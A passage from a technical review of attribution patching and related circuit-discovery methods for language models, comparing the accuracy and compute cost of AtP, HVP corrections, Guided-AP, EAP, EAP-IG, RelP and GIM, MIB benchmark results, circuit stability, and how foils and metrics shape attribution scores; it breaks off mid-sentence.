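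One example is L4H11, a head in the known IOI circuit (head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, counting from zero). Averaged over 50 prompts, its true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. AtP estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who checked only the top 20 would have missed it. Its reliability score was 1.32, far above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang recommend. The HVP correction raised its rank to 12th and the estimate to 0.404, which is still only about half the true effect.

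On Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang tested how well the score identifies heads and neurons whose AtP estimates are off by more than 50%, and found an AUC of 0.70. At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. They also split the components of each model they evaluated into quarters by the size of the activation change. The AUC was above 0.97 in every quarter except the one with the smallest changes. Grouping the components by true effect instead gave the same result.

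The components in the lowest quarter probably account for most of the gap. If the true effect is 0.0001 and the estimate is 0.00004, the error is 60%, although both numbers are too small to matter to a researcher. Rounding can cause errors of this size, and curvature can't predict them. The overall AUC counts these components the same as any others. It also compares components from different quarters, which the figures for each quarter don't. A researcher can set aside the components with the smallest activation changes, because AtP's two forward passes already provide those changes. Sorting by true effect would require the exact patches that AtP is meant to avoid.

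Zhang and Wang propose calculating the score for every component and correcting only those it flags. With a threshold of 0.1 on IOI in GPT-2 small, they report 91% of the full benefit for 26% of the compute. But the score's numerator is the correction, apart from its sign, so calculating the score already produces a one-step correction. Selecting components therefore saves compute only if they then receive a correction with several steps, which takes more compute.

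### HVPs take more compute than exact patches

A one-step HVP correction takes two backward passes, which use about as much compute as four forward passes. A five-step correction uses about as much as 20 forward passes, while an exact patch takes only one forward pass. AtP therefore loses its speed advantage once each component needs its own backward passes.

Zhang and Wang compare the compute used by HVPs mainly with that used by integrated gradients. They estimate that integrated gradients with ten points would take about 25 GPU-days per task for a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. One-step HVPs took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours. Patching each head exactly would take fewer passes than either method and leave no approximation error.

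Zhang and colleagues later measured the difference on neurons in Gemma-2-9B. They corrected only the 256 neurons with the largest AtP estimates in each layer. The table gives the total remaining error on IOI as a share of the total true effect.

| Method | Remaining error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| AtP alone | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Exact patches for the largest estimates | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| HVP, one step, 256 neurons | 1.321% | 18.69 |
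| HVP, five steps, 256 neurons | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Integrated gradients, eight points, 256 neurons | 1.313% | 147.10 |
| Exact patches for all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125.24 |

Correcting 256 neurons with five-step Hessian-vector products (HVPs) took longer than patching all 14,336 neurons exactly. In a separate measurement on Qwen3-8B, one HVP took about as long as 15 exact patches, partly because the implementation ran exact patches in batches of 16 but HVPs one at a time. Even so, the second-order term is more useful for understanding the errors of attribution patching (AtP) than for correcting them.

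### Learning from a few exact patches

Exact patches for the largest estimates lowered the error only from 1.474% to 1.292%, because most of it lay in the thousands of neurons that remained unpatched. Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, uses exact patches to improve those estimates as well. For a single prompt, it works on one layer at a time:

1. Run AtP on all the neurons.
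2. Sort them by the absolute size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups and patch eight random neurons from each group, 64 in total.
3. Subtract each of these neurons' AtP estimates from its exact effect, and take the median of the 64 errors.
4. Among the remaining neurons, patch the 192 with the largest estimates.
5. Keep the exact effects of the 256 patched neurons, and add the median error to every other estimate.

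This works because the errors on one prompt often have the same sign. In roughly half of the cases on Gemma-2-9B, the errors for at least three quarters of a layer's neurons had the same sign. The median is safer than the mean because a few errors are very large. If five errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, their median is 0.03 but their mean is 0.204, and correcting by the mean would make four of the five estimates worse.

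The sample also has to represent ordinary neurons. Zhang and colleagues tried patching only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates and adding the median of their errors to the estimates for the other neurons. This was worse than making no adjustment in eight of nine combinations of model and task.

Compared with spending the same time on exact patches for the largest estimates, Guided-AP lowered the average error on Gemma-2-9B by 17% on IOI, 26% on factual completion and 20% on subject-verb agreement. On Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the reductions ranged from 11% to 24%. The Gemma reductions shrank to between 10% and 23% when Zhang and colleagues compared the same estimates with reference effects calculated at higher numerical precision, so rounding may account for some of the benefit.

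How much time this saves depends on the accuracy required. Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer to bring the remaining error on IOI below 1%, compared with 16.4 seconds for exact patches alone. On subject-verb agreement, Guided-AP was slower, reaching the same target in 1.3 seconds compared with 0.4 for exact patches alone. On factual completion, Guided-AP missed the target, with an error of 1.2%.

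The adjustment does little to help find false negatives. It adds the same number to every unpatched estimate, which leaves their signed order unchanged, so an important neuron far down the list stays there. Ordinary verification already found nearly all of the ten largest effects in these tests, so Guided-AP is mainly useful when the sizes of many effects matter, such as when a researcher wants to add them up.

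### Errors that recur across prompts

AtP often misjudges the same component in the same way on many prompts. If it overestimates a head by about 0.10 on each of ten prompts, subtracting 0.10 from the head's average estimate on new prompts should make that average more accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They made 1,600 exact patches on 50 calibration prompts and calculated each patched head's average error. They then used that error to correct the head's average AtP score over 100 new prompts, without making any exact patches on those prompts.

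On factual completion, this lowered the error of the averages by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, even though only 13% and 18% of heads received a correction. These reductions are relative to uncorrected AtP and leave out the time spent on calibration, so they are not comparable with the 17% to 26% reductions on single prompts, where the baseline had the same amount of time to run exact patches. Using the 1,600 patches directly as estimates of each head's average effect gave 6 to 15 times as much error as using them to correct AtP.

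The corrections did not always carry over to new prompts. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, they made the averages 52% worse. Calibration patches a head mainly on prompts where its AtP estimate is large, and the estimate's errors on those prompts may differ from its errors elsewhere. On subject-verb agreement, the corrections produced no reliable improvement.

Past errors can also help a researcher choose which heads to patch exactly on new prompts. The size of the errors matters more here than their sign. A head whose error alternates between +0.3 and −0.3 has an average error of zero, so it gets no correction, but it is well worth patching. On IOI in Qwen3-8B, with 16 exact patches per prompt, choosing heads by the size of their past errors lowered the error by 12% compared with choosing those with the largest estimates. Both methods used the same total compute over 10,000 prompts. On factual completion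 in the same model, choosing by past errors raised the error by 20%, because the heads with the largest estimates already included those with the largest errors.

Calibration is a worthwhile use of compute only in a long analysis. Where correcting the averages helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it becomes worthwhile after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. Using calibration to choose which heads to patch becomes worthwhile after 1,900 to 24,000 prompts at the smallest budget, depending on the model, the task and the type of calibration. For an analysis of 100 prompts, exact patches for the largest estimates were the better use of compute in every case. Kramár and colleagues averaged over 100 and 120 prompt pairs, too few for either use of calibration to have been worthwhile.

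## Tests on whole circuits: scoring connections and changing the backward pass

The comparisons so far check each score against the effect of patching one component. A researcher who proposes a circuit makes the stronger claim that the selected parts together are enough to produce the behaviour. Testing this means patching everything else at once, and the circuit can fail even if the individual scores are accurate.

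### Keeping the selected parts and replacing the rest

To test a circuit, researchers run the clean prompt, let the selected parts compute normally and overwrite all the others with their contrast-prompt activations. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, measure the result on a scale from 0 (everything replaced) to 1 (the full model):

faithfulness = [ m(circuit) − m(nothing kept) ] / [ m(full model) − m(nothing kept) ]

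On the "shops" prompts, the full model's logit difference is 3.34, and replacing everything gives −3.20. A circuit that reaches 2.00 therefore has a faithfulness of 5.20 / 6.54, or 0.80. Faithfulness can exceed 1. If a circuit leaves out heads that oppose the correct name and its logit difference rises to 5.34, its faithfulness is 1.31.

Good single-component scores can produce a poor circuit when two components are redundant. Suppose A and B each add 3 to the metric on their own, but only 3 together. C and D add 1 each. The metric is 5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt.

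| Component | Effect of its contrast activation in the clean run | Effect of its clean activation in the contrast run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 3 |
| C | −1 | 1 |
| D | −1 | 1 |

If the circuit can have only two parts, choosing by the first column gives C and D, with a faithfulness of 0.4, and choosing by the second gives A and B, with 0.6. The best choice is one part from each pair, such as A and C, which reaches 0.8. The numbers in the table are exact, so estimating single patches more accurately would not help.

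The name movers and their backups in the IOI circuit have this problem. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) scored them by ordinary patching and found a larger effect for the backups (0.74) than for the regular name movers (0.14). The paper then averaged over many sets of patched heads, holding some later components at their clean values so that they couldn't compensate. With this method, the name movers scored higher (1.16) than the backups (0.60).

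### Scoring connections

A component's output may matter to one later component but not to others, and a single score for the component can't show this. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, therefore applied attribution patching to edges, the connections between components. Each edge runs from a sender to a later receiver that reads the sender's output from the residual stream.

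The receiver's input h(v) is the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs. Replacing the output of sender u in that input alone changes it by a′(u) − a(u), the difference between the sender's contrast and clean outputs. A first-order approximation of the effect on the metric is

score(u → v) = [ a′(u) − a(u) ] · ∂m/∂h(v)

This is edge attribution patching (EAP). One backward pass gives the gradient at every receiver's input, so EAP takes no more passes than AtP. If each head's query, key and value inputs count as separate receivers, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and exact patching would need a forward pass for each edge.

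Suppose a sender's output changes by (1, −2) and it has only two receivers, with gradients of (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.3). The edge scores are 0.5 and −0.6. The gradient at the sender's output is the sum of the receivers' gradients, (0.5, 0.3), so the component score is only −0.1. The edge scores show separately two effects that nearly cancel in the component score.

EAP can't use a metric whose gradient is zero on the clean run, because every edge would score zero. One example is the KL divergence between the patched and clean predictions, which measures how far apart the two probability distributions are. On the clean run they are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

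Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC, an earlier method that patches edges one at a time and discards those with little effect. They measured how well each method recovered the circuits that researchers had proposed for three tasks: IOI, predicting a year later than a given one, and completing Python documentation. EAP had the highest AUC on two tasks, and ACDC had the highest on the third.

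Yet EAP approximated exact patching poorly. On the Python task, its scores explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). It could evidently separate important edges from unimportant ones without measuring their effects well. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept improved the results, which supports using EAP for screening. But the published circuits are imperfect, so a method could be penalized for finding a real edge that earlier researchers had missed. Later comparisons therefore rely more on faithfulness.

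### Averaging gradients between the prompts

EAP has the same weakness as AtP where the gradient at the clean prompt is nearly flat. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) mixes the input embeddings of the two prompts in different proportions, runs the model on each mixture and averages the gradients:

score(u → v) = [ a′(u) − a(u) ] · average of ∂m/∂h(v) over the mixtures

Mueller and colleagues use five mixtures, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. Including the two runs that supply the activations, EAP-IG takes about as much compute as 17 forward passes, compared with four for EAP. All the edges share these gradients, so the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of edges, whereas applying integrated gradients to one component at a time takes more passes for each added component.

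The sharing also changes what EAP-IG estimates. A mixed input alters every component at once, so adding more mixtures doesn't bring the score closer to the effect of patching one edge. A second version of EAP-IG mixes activations one layer at a time instead, so a 32-layer model needs 160 steps at five steps per layer.

### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Two other methods keep a single backward pass but change how it treats non-linear operations. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching (RelP), which multiplies the activation difference by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation instead of the gradient. Relevance propagation divides a network's output among its inputs, layer by layer, using rules that aim to keep the total constant. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* introduces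 gradient interaction modifications (GIM), which uses some of the same rules.

| Operation | RelP | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Holds the divisor constant | Holds the divisor constant |
| Softmax in attention | Holds the attention weights constant | Computes the gradient at a higher temperature |
| Product of two computed quantities | Halves the gradient in gated MLP blocks | Halves it in gated MLP blocks and in both attention products |
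| Activation function such as GELU | Treats the output as the input times a fixed factor | No change |

The halving rule prevents double counting. For example, suppose the metric is z², which is z times itself. Moving z from 2 to 0 changes the metric by −4, but the gradient estimate is −8, so halving it gives the correct value. For a small move from 2 to 2.1, the true change is 0.41, the gradient estimate is 0.40, and the halved estimate is 0.20. The rule therefore works better for replacing a value with zero than for a small difference between matched prompts. It also fails when a component affects only one of the two factors.

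Holding attention weights constant has a clearer drawback, because credit passes only through the values. In IOI, some heads steer attention away from "John" by changing the name movers' queries, and they would get no credit for this effect.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and AtP with exact patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models. RelP correlated better with the exact effects, especially for the residual stream and the MLP blocks, where Nanda had found AtP weak. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for AtP. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. A high correlation doesn't mean that the estimates are the right size, since halving all of them would leave the correlation unchanged.

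RelP also did well in a joint test on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, where its circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps and used a fraction of the compute. The choice of unit mattered more than the choice of method. Sparse autoencoders re-express activations as combinations of a few interpretable features. About 100 such features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that RelP also works well for edges between larger modules.

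GIM's change to softmax addresses attention to several positions with similar values, where the gradient for each position's score nearly vanishes. Write s(j) for the attention weight on position j and g(j) for the metric's derivative with respect to that weight. Then

gradient for the score of position j = s(j) × Σ s(k) × [ g(j) − g(k) ], summing over the other positions k

If all the positions with sizeable weights have the same derivative g, their differences are zero. Suppose three positions have scores of 5, 5 and 0 and derivatives of 1, 1 and 0. The weights are 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, so the gradient for the first score is about 0.0017. To estimate the effect of changing several scores together, GIM divides all scores by 2 and recomputes the weights during the backward pass. The third weight rises to 0.039, and the gradient for the first score rises to 0.019, ignoring a constant factor.

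The softmax rule seems to contribute less than GIM's other two rules. In tests that scored input words on six datasets with Llama-3.2-1B, dropping the softmax rule lowered one measure of faithfulness by 0.01 to 0.04. Dropping either of the other two lowered it by 0.07 to 0.34.

The information flow routes method scores an edge by how similar the sender's output is to the receiver's input, treating high similarity as evidence that the sender wrote what the receiver reads. It needs no backward pass or contrast prompt but, like UNPACK, it can give high scores to senders that write the same large vector on every prompt.

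### Results on the MIB benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests these methods on IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Its four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and summarise the resulting curve with two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so it rewards circuits that favour the correct answer more than the full model does. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalises deviations from the full model in either direction.

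*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. The table averages the figures from this paper, and those from the MIB and GIM papers, over 11 combinations of model and task.

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking of edges | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Information flow routes | 0.40 | 0.61 |
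| AtP on whole components | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| EAP with contrast activations | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, mixed activations | 1.30 | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG, mixed inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | Similar to EAP-IG |

The two EAP rows differ only in the values that replace the sender's clean output. Contrast activations do better on both measures, partly because the benchmark replaces the rest of the model with contrast activations. But on IOI in Qwen2.5-0.5B, average activations gave a CPR of 0.71 and contrast activations only 0.26. A short list found with one kind of replacement may therefore score poorly when tested with another.

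Scoring edges works better on average than scoring whole components, because adding a component to the circuit also adds all of its outgoing edges, which quickly uses up the size limit. But on the colour questions in Llama-3.1-8B, AtP with integrated gradients on whole components had a CPR of 1.87, compared with 1.05 for EAP-IG on edges.

Exact patching of every edge was feasible only in the two smallest models, and it wasn't always best. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it had a CPR of 2.30, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. In Qwen2.5-0.5B it did worse than EAP-IG, with a CPR of 1.21 against 1.63 and a CMD of 0.49 against 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because limited compute meant they used fewer examples for exact patching, and because it still tests edges one at a time.

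### Later entries and the trouble with the top score

In the 2025 competition, one team averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a mask trained to select which edges to keep. This raised CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small to 2.43. Another team resampled the training prompts and dropped edges whose scores changed sign between samples. This and other changes to how they selected edges raised CPR on IOI in Llama-3.1-8B from EAP-IG's 2.08 to 2.39. But their CMD on the colour questions with Llama was worse, at 0.45 compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

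Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr) ranked first on the leaderboard in 2026, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a score for every component instead of computing it from a few gradients. At each training step, they choose a random circuit size, partly replace the components that rank too low to fit, and adjust the scores to improve the model's answer. This optimises the joint test directly at every circuit size.

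An average of 5.6 means the circuits favour the correct answer several times as strongly as the full model does. Arora and colleagues point out that CPR has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some sizes can offset low faithfulness at others. They add that large circuits dominate the score. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because its faithfulness rises to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it.

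Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that most of MAttr's lead in CPR came from circuits that scored higher than the full model. Their figures for 12 combinations of model and task imply an average CMD of 0.92 for MAttr's circuits and 0.24 for those of their own method, JuntaLearner. MAttr's curve rose earlier, though, so its small circuits were better. MAttr may be a reasonable choice for finding parts that promote an answer, but its circuits poorly reflect how strongly the model favors that answer.

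JuntaLearner patches whole sets of heads, learns which sets have large effects and gradually shrinks the sets. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared it with other rankings of attention heads on 15 model-task pairs, giving more weight to small circuits. Besides faithfulness, they measured how much of the logit difference disappears when they replace the circuit itself, and that amount minus the average damage to other tasks.

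| Ranking | Faithfulness | Effect of replacing the circuit | Effect minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of single heads | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

Exact patching of single heads does almost as well as the method designed for interactions, so redundancy seems to do less harm on average than the IOI example suggests. JuntaLearner's advantage is speed on large models. On the slowest task for Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes, while exact patching took 97 minutes. EAP beats EAP-IG here but loses to it on MIB, so the better method depends on the components and the measure.

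The table ranks heads by how much they support the correct answer. Ranking them by the absolute value of their scores, ignoring their sign, lowered faithfulness from 0.53 to 0.43 for EAP and from 0.59 to 0.50 for exact patching. Absolute values are useful for finding every head with a large effect, but a circuit built from them also includes heads that oppose the correct answer.

### How much a circuit depends on the sample

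Repeating the analysis with a different sample of prompts may produce a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much an edge's score varies from prompt to prompt in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation was often about half the mean with exact patching, but often exceeded the mean with EAP.

Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. An edge that scores far above the cut-off should stay in the circuit, while edges near the cut-off move in and out of it from one sample of prompts to another.

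Méloux and colleagues tested how much EAP-IG's circuits change with the data. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and ran EAP-IG on each. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Across three models and three tasks, the average index was 0.561. Two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72 edges at that index. Paraphrasing the prompts gave more similar circuits, with an index of 0.799.

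Changing the settings had a larger effect. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one variant's circuit had a Jaccard index of 0.071 with the median circuit. The two circuits had nine and six edges and shared one. Low overlap between such small circuits is weak evidence that the model has many equally good mechanisms, especially since neither circuit was faithful. All seven variants on this task gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

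Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index across at least 100 resampled datasets is above 0.8. For a short list of components, reporting how often each one appears may be more useful, since a few may recur in every sample even when the whole circuit falls short of 0.8.

Mixing different kinds of prompt can add to the instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different sentence templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, so it analysed each template separately. A component that is essential for one template may rank low when scores are averaged over several.

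### Whether a circuit is specific to its task

Stable components can still be uninformative if they matter for every task. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using EAP-IG and RelP on six tasks in five models. They selected the top 10% of components on each of 1,000 examples and defined a task's circuit as the components selected on at least half of them.

For attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the circuits were consistent across a task's examples. A median of 88.6% of an example's top components belonged to the task's circuit under EAP-IG, and 78.4% under RelP. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit under EAP-IG, and by 5.4 points more under RelP. Li and Subramani removed components by setting their outputs to zero, but replacing the outputs with averages led to the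 same conclusions.

Individual neurons showed the opposite pattern. Only about 4% of an example's top neurons belonged to the task's circuit, but removing that circuit hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's circuit did. A short list of neurons can therefore be specific to a task and still miss most of the neurons that matter on a given prompt.

Shared MLP blocks explain much of the lack of specificity among larger components. They made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models. The attribution method also contributes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the top attention heads for different tasks in Qwen3-1.7B had an average overlap of 0.28 with EAP-IG and 0.12 with exact patching, a difference that the model itself can't explain.

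Li and Subramani also found that the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped less (average Jaccard index of 0.23) than the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks (0.56). These results are a reason to check, before interpreting a high-ranking component, whether a second method also finds it and whether removing it harms unrelated tasks.

### Finding circuits without a contrast prompt

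A good contrast prompt is often hard to write. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, replace it with paraphrases of the clean prompt. Their method, spectral circuit analysis, takes gradients with respect to the model's weights and works as follows:

1. For each example, compute the gradient of the task loss on several paraphrases and average the results.
2. Within each layer, treating attention and MLP weights separately, use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the gradients' total squared size across examples.
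3. Score each head or MLP weight matrix by its share of those directions, adjusted for its number of weights, and multiply this by how closely the gradients in its group agree across examples.

The method performed about as well as or better than EAP and its variants on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the known circuit. The method uses neither activation differences nor a contrast prompt, so this agreement is stronger evidence for those heads than a second run of EAP with different settings would be.

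The method still depends on contrast in other ways. Its metric can be a logit difference, which requires a foil, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested its rankings by patching in activations from a contrast prompt. It scores only 168 units in GPT-2 small (the 144 heads and two weight matrices in each of the twelve MLP blocks), so it can't produce a short list of neurons.

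## What contrasting two outputs or two prompts removes

Researchers use the word "contrast" for two comparisons. An output contrast subtracts the foil's logit from the target's logit on a single prompt. An input contrast compares a component's activation on the clean prompt with its activation on the contrast prompt. Direct logit attribution (DLA) needs only an output contrast. Attribution patching (AtP) normally uses an input contrast, and its metric is often a logit difference, which adds an output contrast. Kramár and colleagues' main tests used a contrast prompt without a foil. AtP can also replace the contrast activations with zeros, which removes the need for a contrast prompt but still allows a foil.

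Contrasting two outputs removes what a head adds equally to both, while contrasting two prompts removes whatever stays the same across them. Suppose a head has the same output on every prompt and raises the logit for "John" by 0.5 more than the logit for "Mary". DLA with "John" as the foil gives the head a score of −0.5, while AtP gives it zero because the head's output never changes. If a head instead raises both names' logits by 2.0 on the clean prompt and by 1.0 on the contrast prompt, it has no direct effect on the logit difference, but patching in its output from the contrast prompt lowers Mary's logit by 1.0.

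### What subtracting the foil cancels

Suppose three components make these direct contributions to the logits of the two names:

| Component | "Mary" | "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| Total | 4.2 | 3.4 | 0.8 |

A contributes the most to Mary's logit, and C raises it slightly. But A contributes nothing to the difference between Mary's logit and John's. B produces the preference for "Mary", and C reduces it. Both rankings are correct, since the first explains why Mary's logit is 4.2 and the second explains why it is 0.8 higher than John's.

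Log probabilities give the same difference. With Z for the sum of the exponentials of all the logits,

log p(Mary) = logit(Mary) − log Z

log p(John) = logit(John) − log Z

log p(Mary) − log p(John) = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

The other tokens in the vocabulary enter only through Z, so they don't affect the difference, but they do affect a single log probability. Suppose the exponentials of the other tokens' logits add up to 10. Mary then has a probability of 63% and John 28%. Removing A lowers both names' logits by 3.0, which reduces Mary's probability to 22% and John's to 10%. Mary's log probability falls by 1.03, but Mary is still 2.2 times as probable as John.

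The gradient shows what a log probability compares the target with:

gradient of log p(T) with respect to logit(w) = 1 − p(T) if w is the target, and −p(w) otherwise

The gradient of the target's log probability contrasts the target with every other token, weighting each by its own probability. If the foil is the only other token with significant probability, this gradient is p(F) times the gradient of the logit difference. AtP then ranks components in the same order with either metric, but the log-probability scores shrink as the target's probability rises. On the clean "shops" prompt, the foil, John, has 3.4% of the two names' combined probability, so the log-probability scores would be about a thirtieth as large as the logit-difference scores.

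### Comparing metrics

| Metric | A component that raises both names | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Target's logit | Counts in full | Includes shifts that all tokens share |
| Target's log probability | Counts if other tokens are still likely | Barely changes once the target is nearly certain |
| Target's probability | Counts if other tokens are still likely | Depends heavily on the starting point |
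| Logit difference | Cancels | Can rise only because the foil falls |

Adding 2 to the target's logit raises its probability to 73% if it started at 27%, but only to 1.5% if it started at 0.2%. Accuracy is coarser still, since a component that adds 0.5 to the target's logit doesn't affect it unless the top answer changes. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because it is nearly linear in what components add to the residual stream. They still recommend using several metrics, which takes little extra compute after the forward pass.

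Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) tested this on IOI in GPT-2 small, where two heads are known to lower the correct name's logit. The contrast prompts changed the second "John" to "Mary", and the experiment restored one head at a time from the clean prompt. A head counted as detected if its average effect over 500 prompts was at least two standard deviations from the mean.

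Zhang and Nanda found both opposing heads using the logit difference, but only one using probability. The clean prompt's answer had a probability of only 0.03 on the contrast prompts, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03, which is barely above the 0.027 fall needed for detection. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.0005, and they found neither head using probability but still found both using the logit difference.

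Unlike the logit difference, KL divergence penalises any change in the output distribution. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports worse results with the logit difference when testing subgraphs. But KL divergence also includes changes unrelated to the task, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports numerical problems with it. Another drawback for AtP is that its gradient is zero on the unpatched clean run.

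### Choosing a foil

The choice of foil determines which computation cancels. The foil should be plausible in the same place as the target, so that whatever makes the model expect that kind of word raises both tokens. If component A raised names but not articles, it would keep its score of 3.0 with "the" as the foil for "Mary". *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), for example, looks for plausible foils among the model's ten most likely tokens.

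The foil should also differ from the target mainly in the feature under study. After "The keys on the table", "is" is a good foil for "are" because the two differ in number but not tense. The foil "was" also differs in tense, so a component that only tracks tense could score high.

Finally, the model should clearly prefer one of the two outputs. If "Mary" leads "John" by only 0.05, there is hardly any preference to explain. Measures that divide by this lead also become unstable, because a change of 0.05 then counts as 100%.

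When two prompts are contrasted, the second should reverse the model's ranking of the original answer over the alternative, or at least remove it. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studies how models close nested parentheses, kept a contrast prompt only if it made the clean prompt's answer less likely than the alternative. If no candidate passed, it relaxed this rule. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) used pairs such as "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of", and added the same list of permitted answers to both. Without the list, a model might continue both sentences with "the", leaving no difference in output to explain.

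### What disappears with the shared part

Nanda lists several processes that probably run alongside the IOI circuit. Some recognise English text or predict that a name comes next, and others raise the logit of every name that has already appeared. The logit difference removes their effects to the extent that they raise "Mary" and "John" equally. Zhang and Nanda count this as an advantage, because a head that raises the logits of all names doesn't help the model choose between two of them.

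Contrasting "Mary" with "John" is a disadvantage if the aim is to explain why the model outputs "Mary" at all. In the example above, removing A lowers Mary's probability from 63% to 22% but leaves Mary ahead of John. Removing B lowers it only to 29% but puts John first. A has the larger effect on how likely "Mary" is, yet its score with "John" as the foil is zero.

A second foil can recover some of the missing computation:

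| Foil for "Mary" | Computation that the comparison keeps |
|---|---|
| "John" | Choosing between the two names in the sentence |
| "Susan" | Favouring a name from the sentence over one that isn't in it |
| "the" | Favouring a name over an article |

These scores fit together exactly, since

logit(Mary) − logit(the) = [ logit(Mary) − logit(John) ] + [ logit(John) − logit(the) ]

Every component's score against "the" therefore splits into a part for choosing between the names and a part for preferring a name to an article. Each extra foil requires only one more dot product per component in DLA, and one more backward pass in AtP.

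### Nearly identical tokens

The logit difference depends on d, the difference between the two tokens' unembedding columns. If the columns point in nearly the same direction, as they may for two spellings of a word, d is short. For columns of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.98,

length of d = √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2

A component's dot product with d can't exceed the length of its output times the length of d, so all the scores are small, however strongly the components promote the word. Dividing them by 0.2 makes them larger but doesn't change their order.

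Small errors also matter more. If a component adds 10.0 to one spelling and 9.9 to the other, its score is 0.1, and a 1% error in either number is about as large as the score. The remaining difference may be mostly about spelling, so such a pair is a poor choice for studying why the model chose the word.

### Several valid answers

After "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", any ending from 33 to 99 is valid. Comparing one valid ending with one invalid ending ignores all the others, and comparing two valid endings cancels the preference for years after 1732. A metric can instead compare whole sets of tokens. For subject-verb agreement, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* subtracts the total probability of plural verbs from that of singular verbs. It notes that other researchers do the same subtraction with summed logits.

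When the two sets differ in size, summing logits no longer cancels shared computation. With 67 valid endings and 33 invalid ones, a component that raises every logit by 1 gets a score of 34. Averaging within each set fixes this, but still gives unlikely tokens the same weight as likely ones. If the logit of "is" falls from 5 to 4 and that of "sits" rises from 1 to 3, their sum rises from 6 to 7, even though the sum of their exponentials falls from 151 to 75.

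The log odds between the sets avoid both problems:

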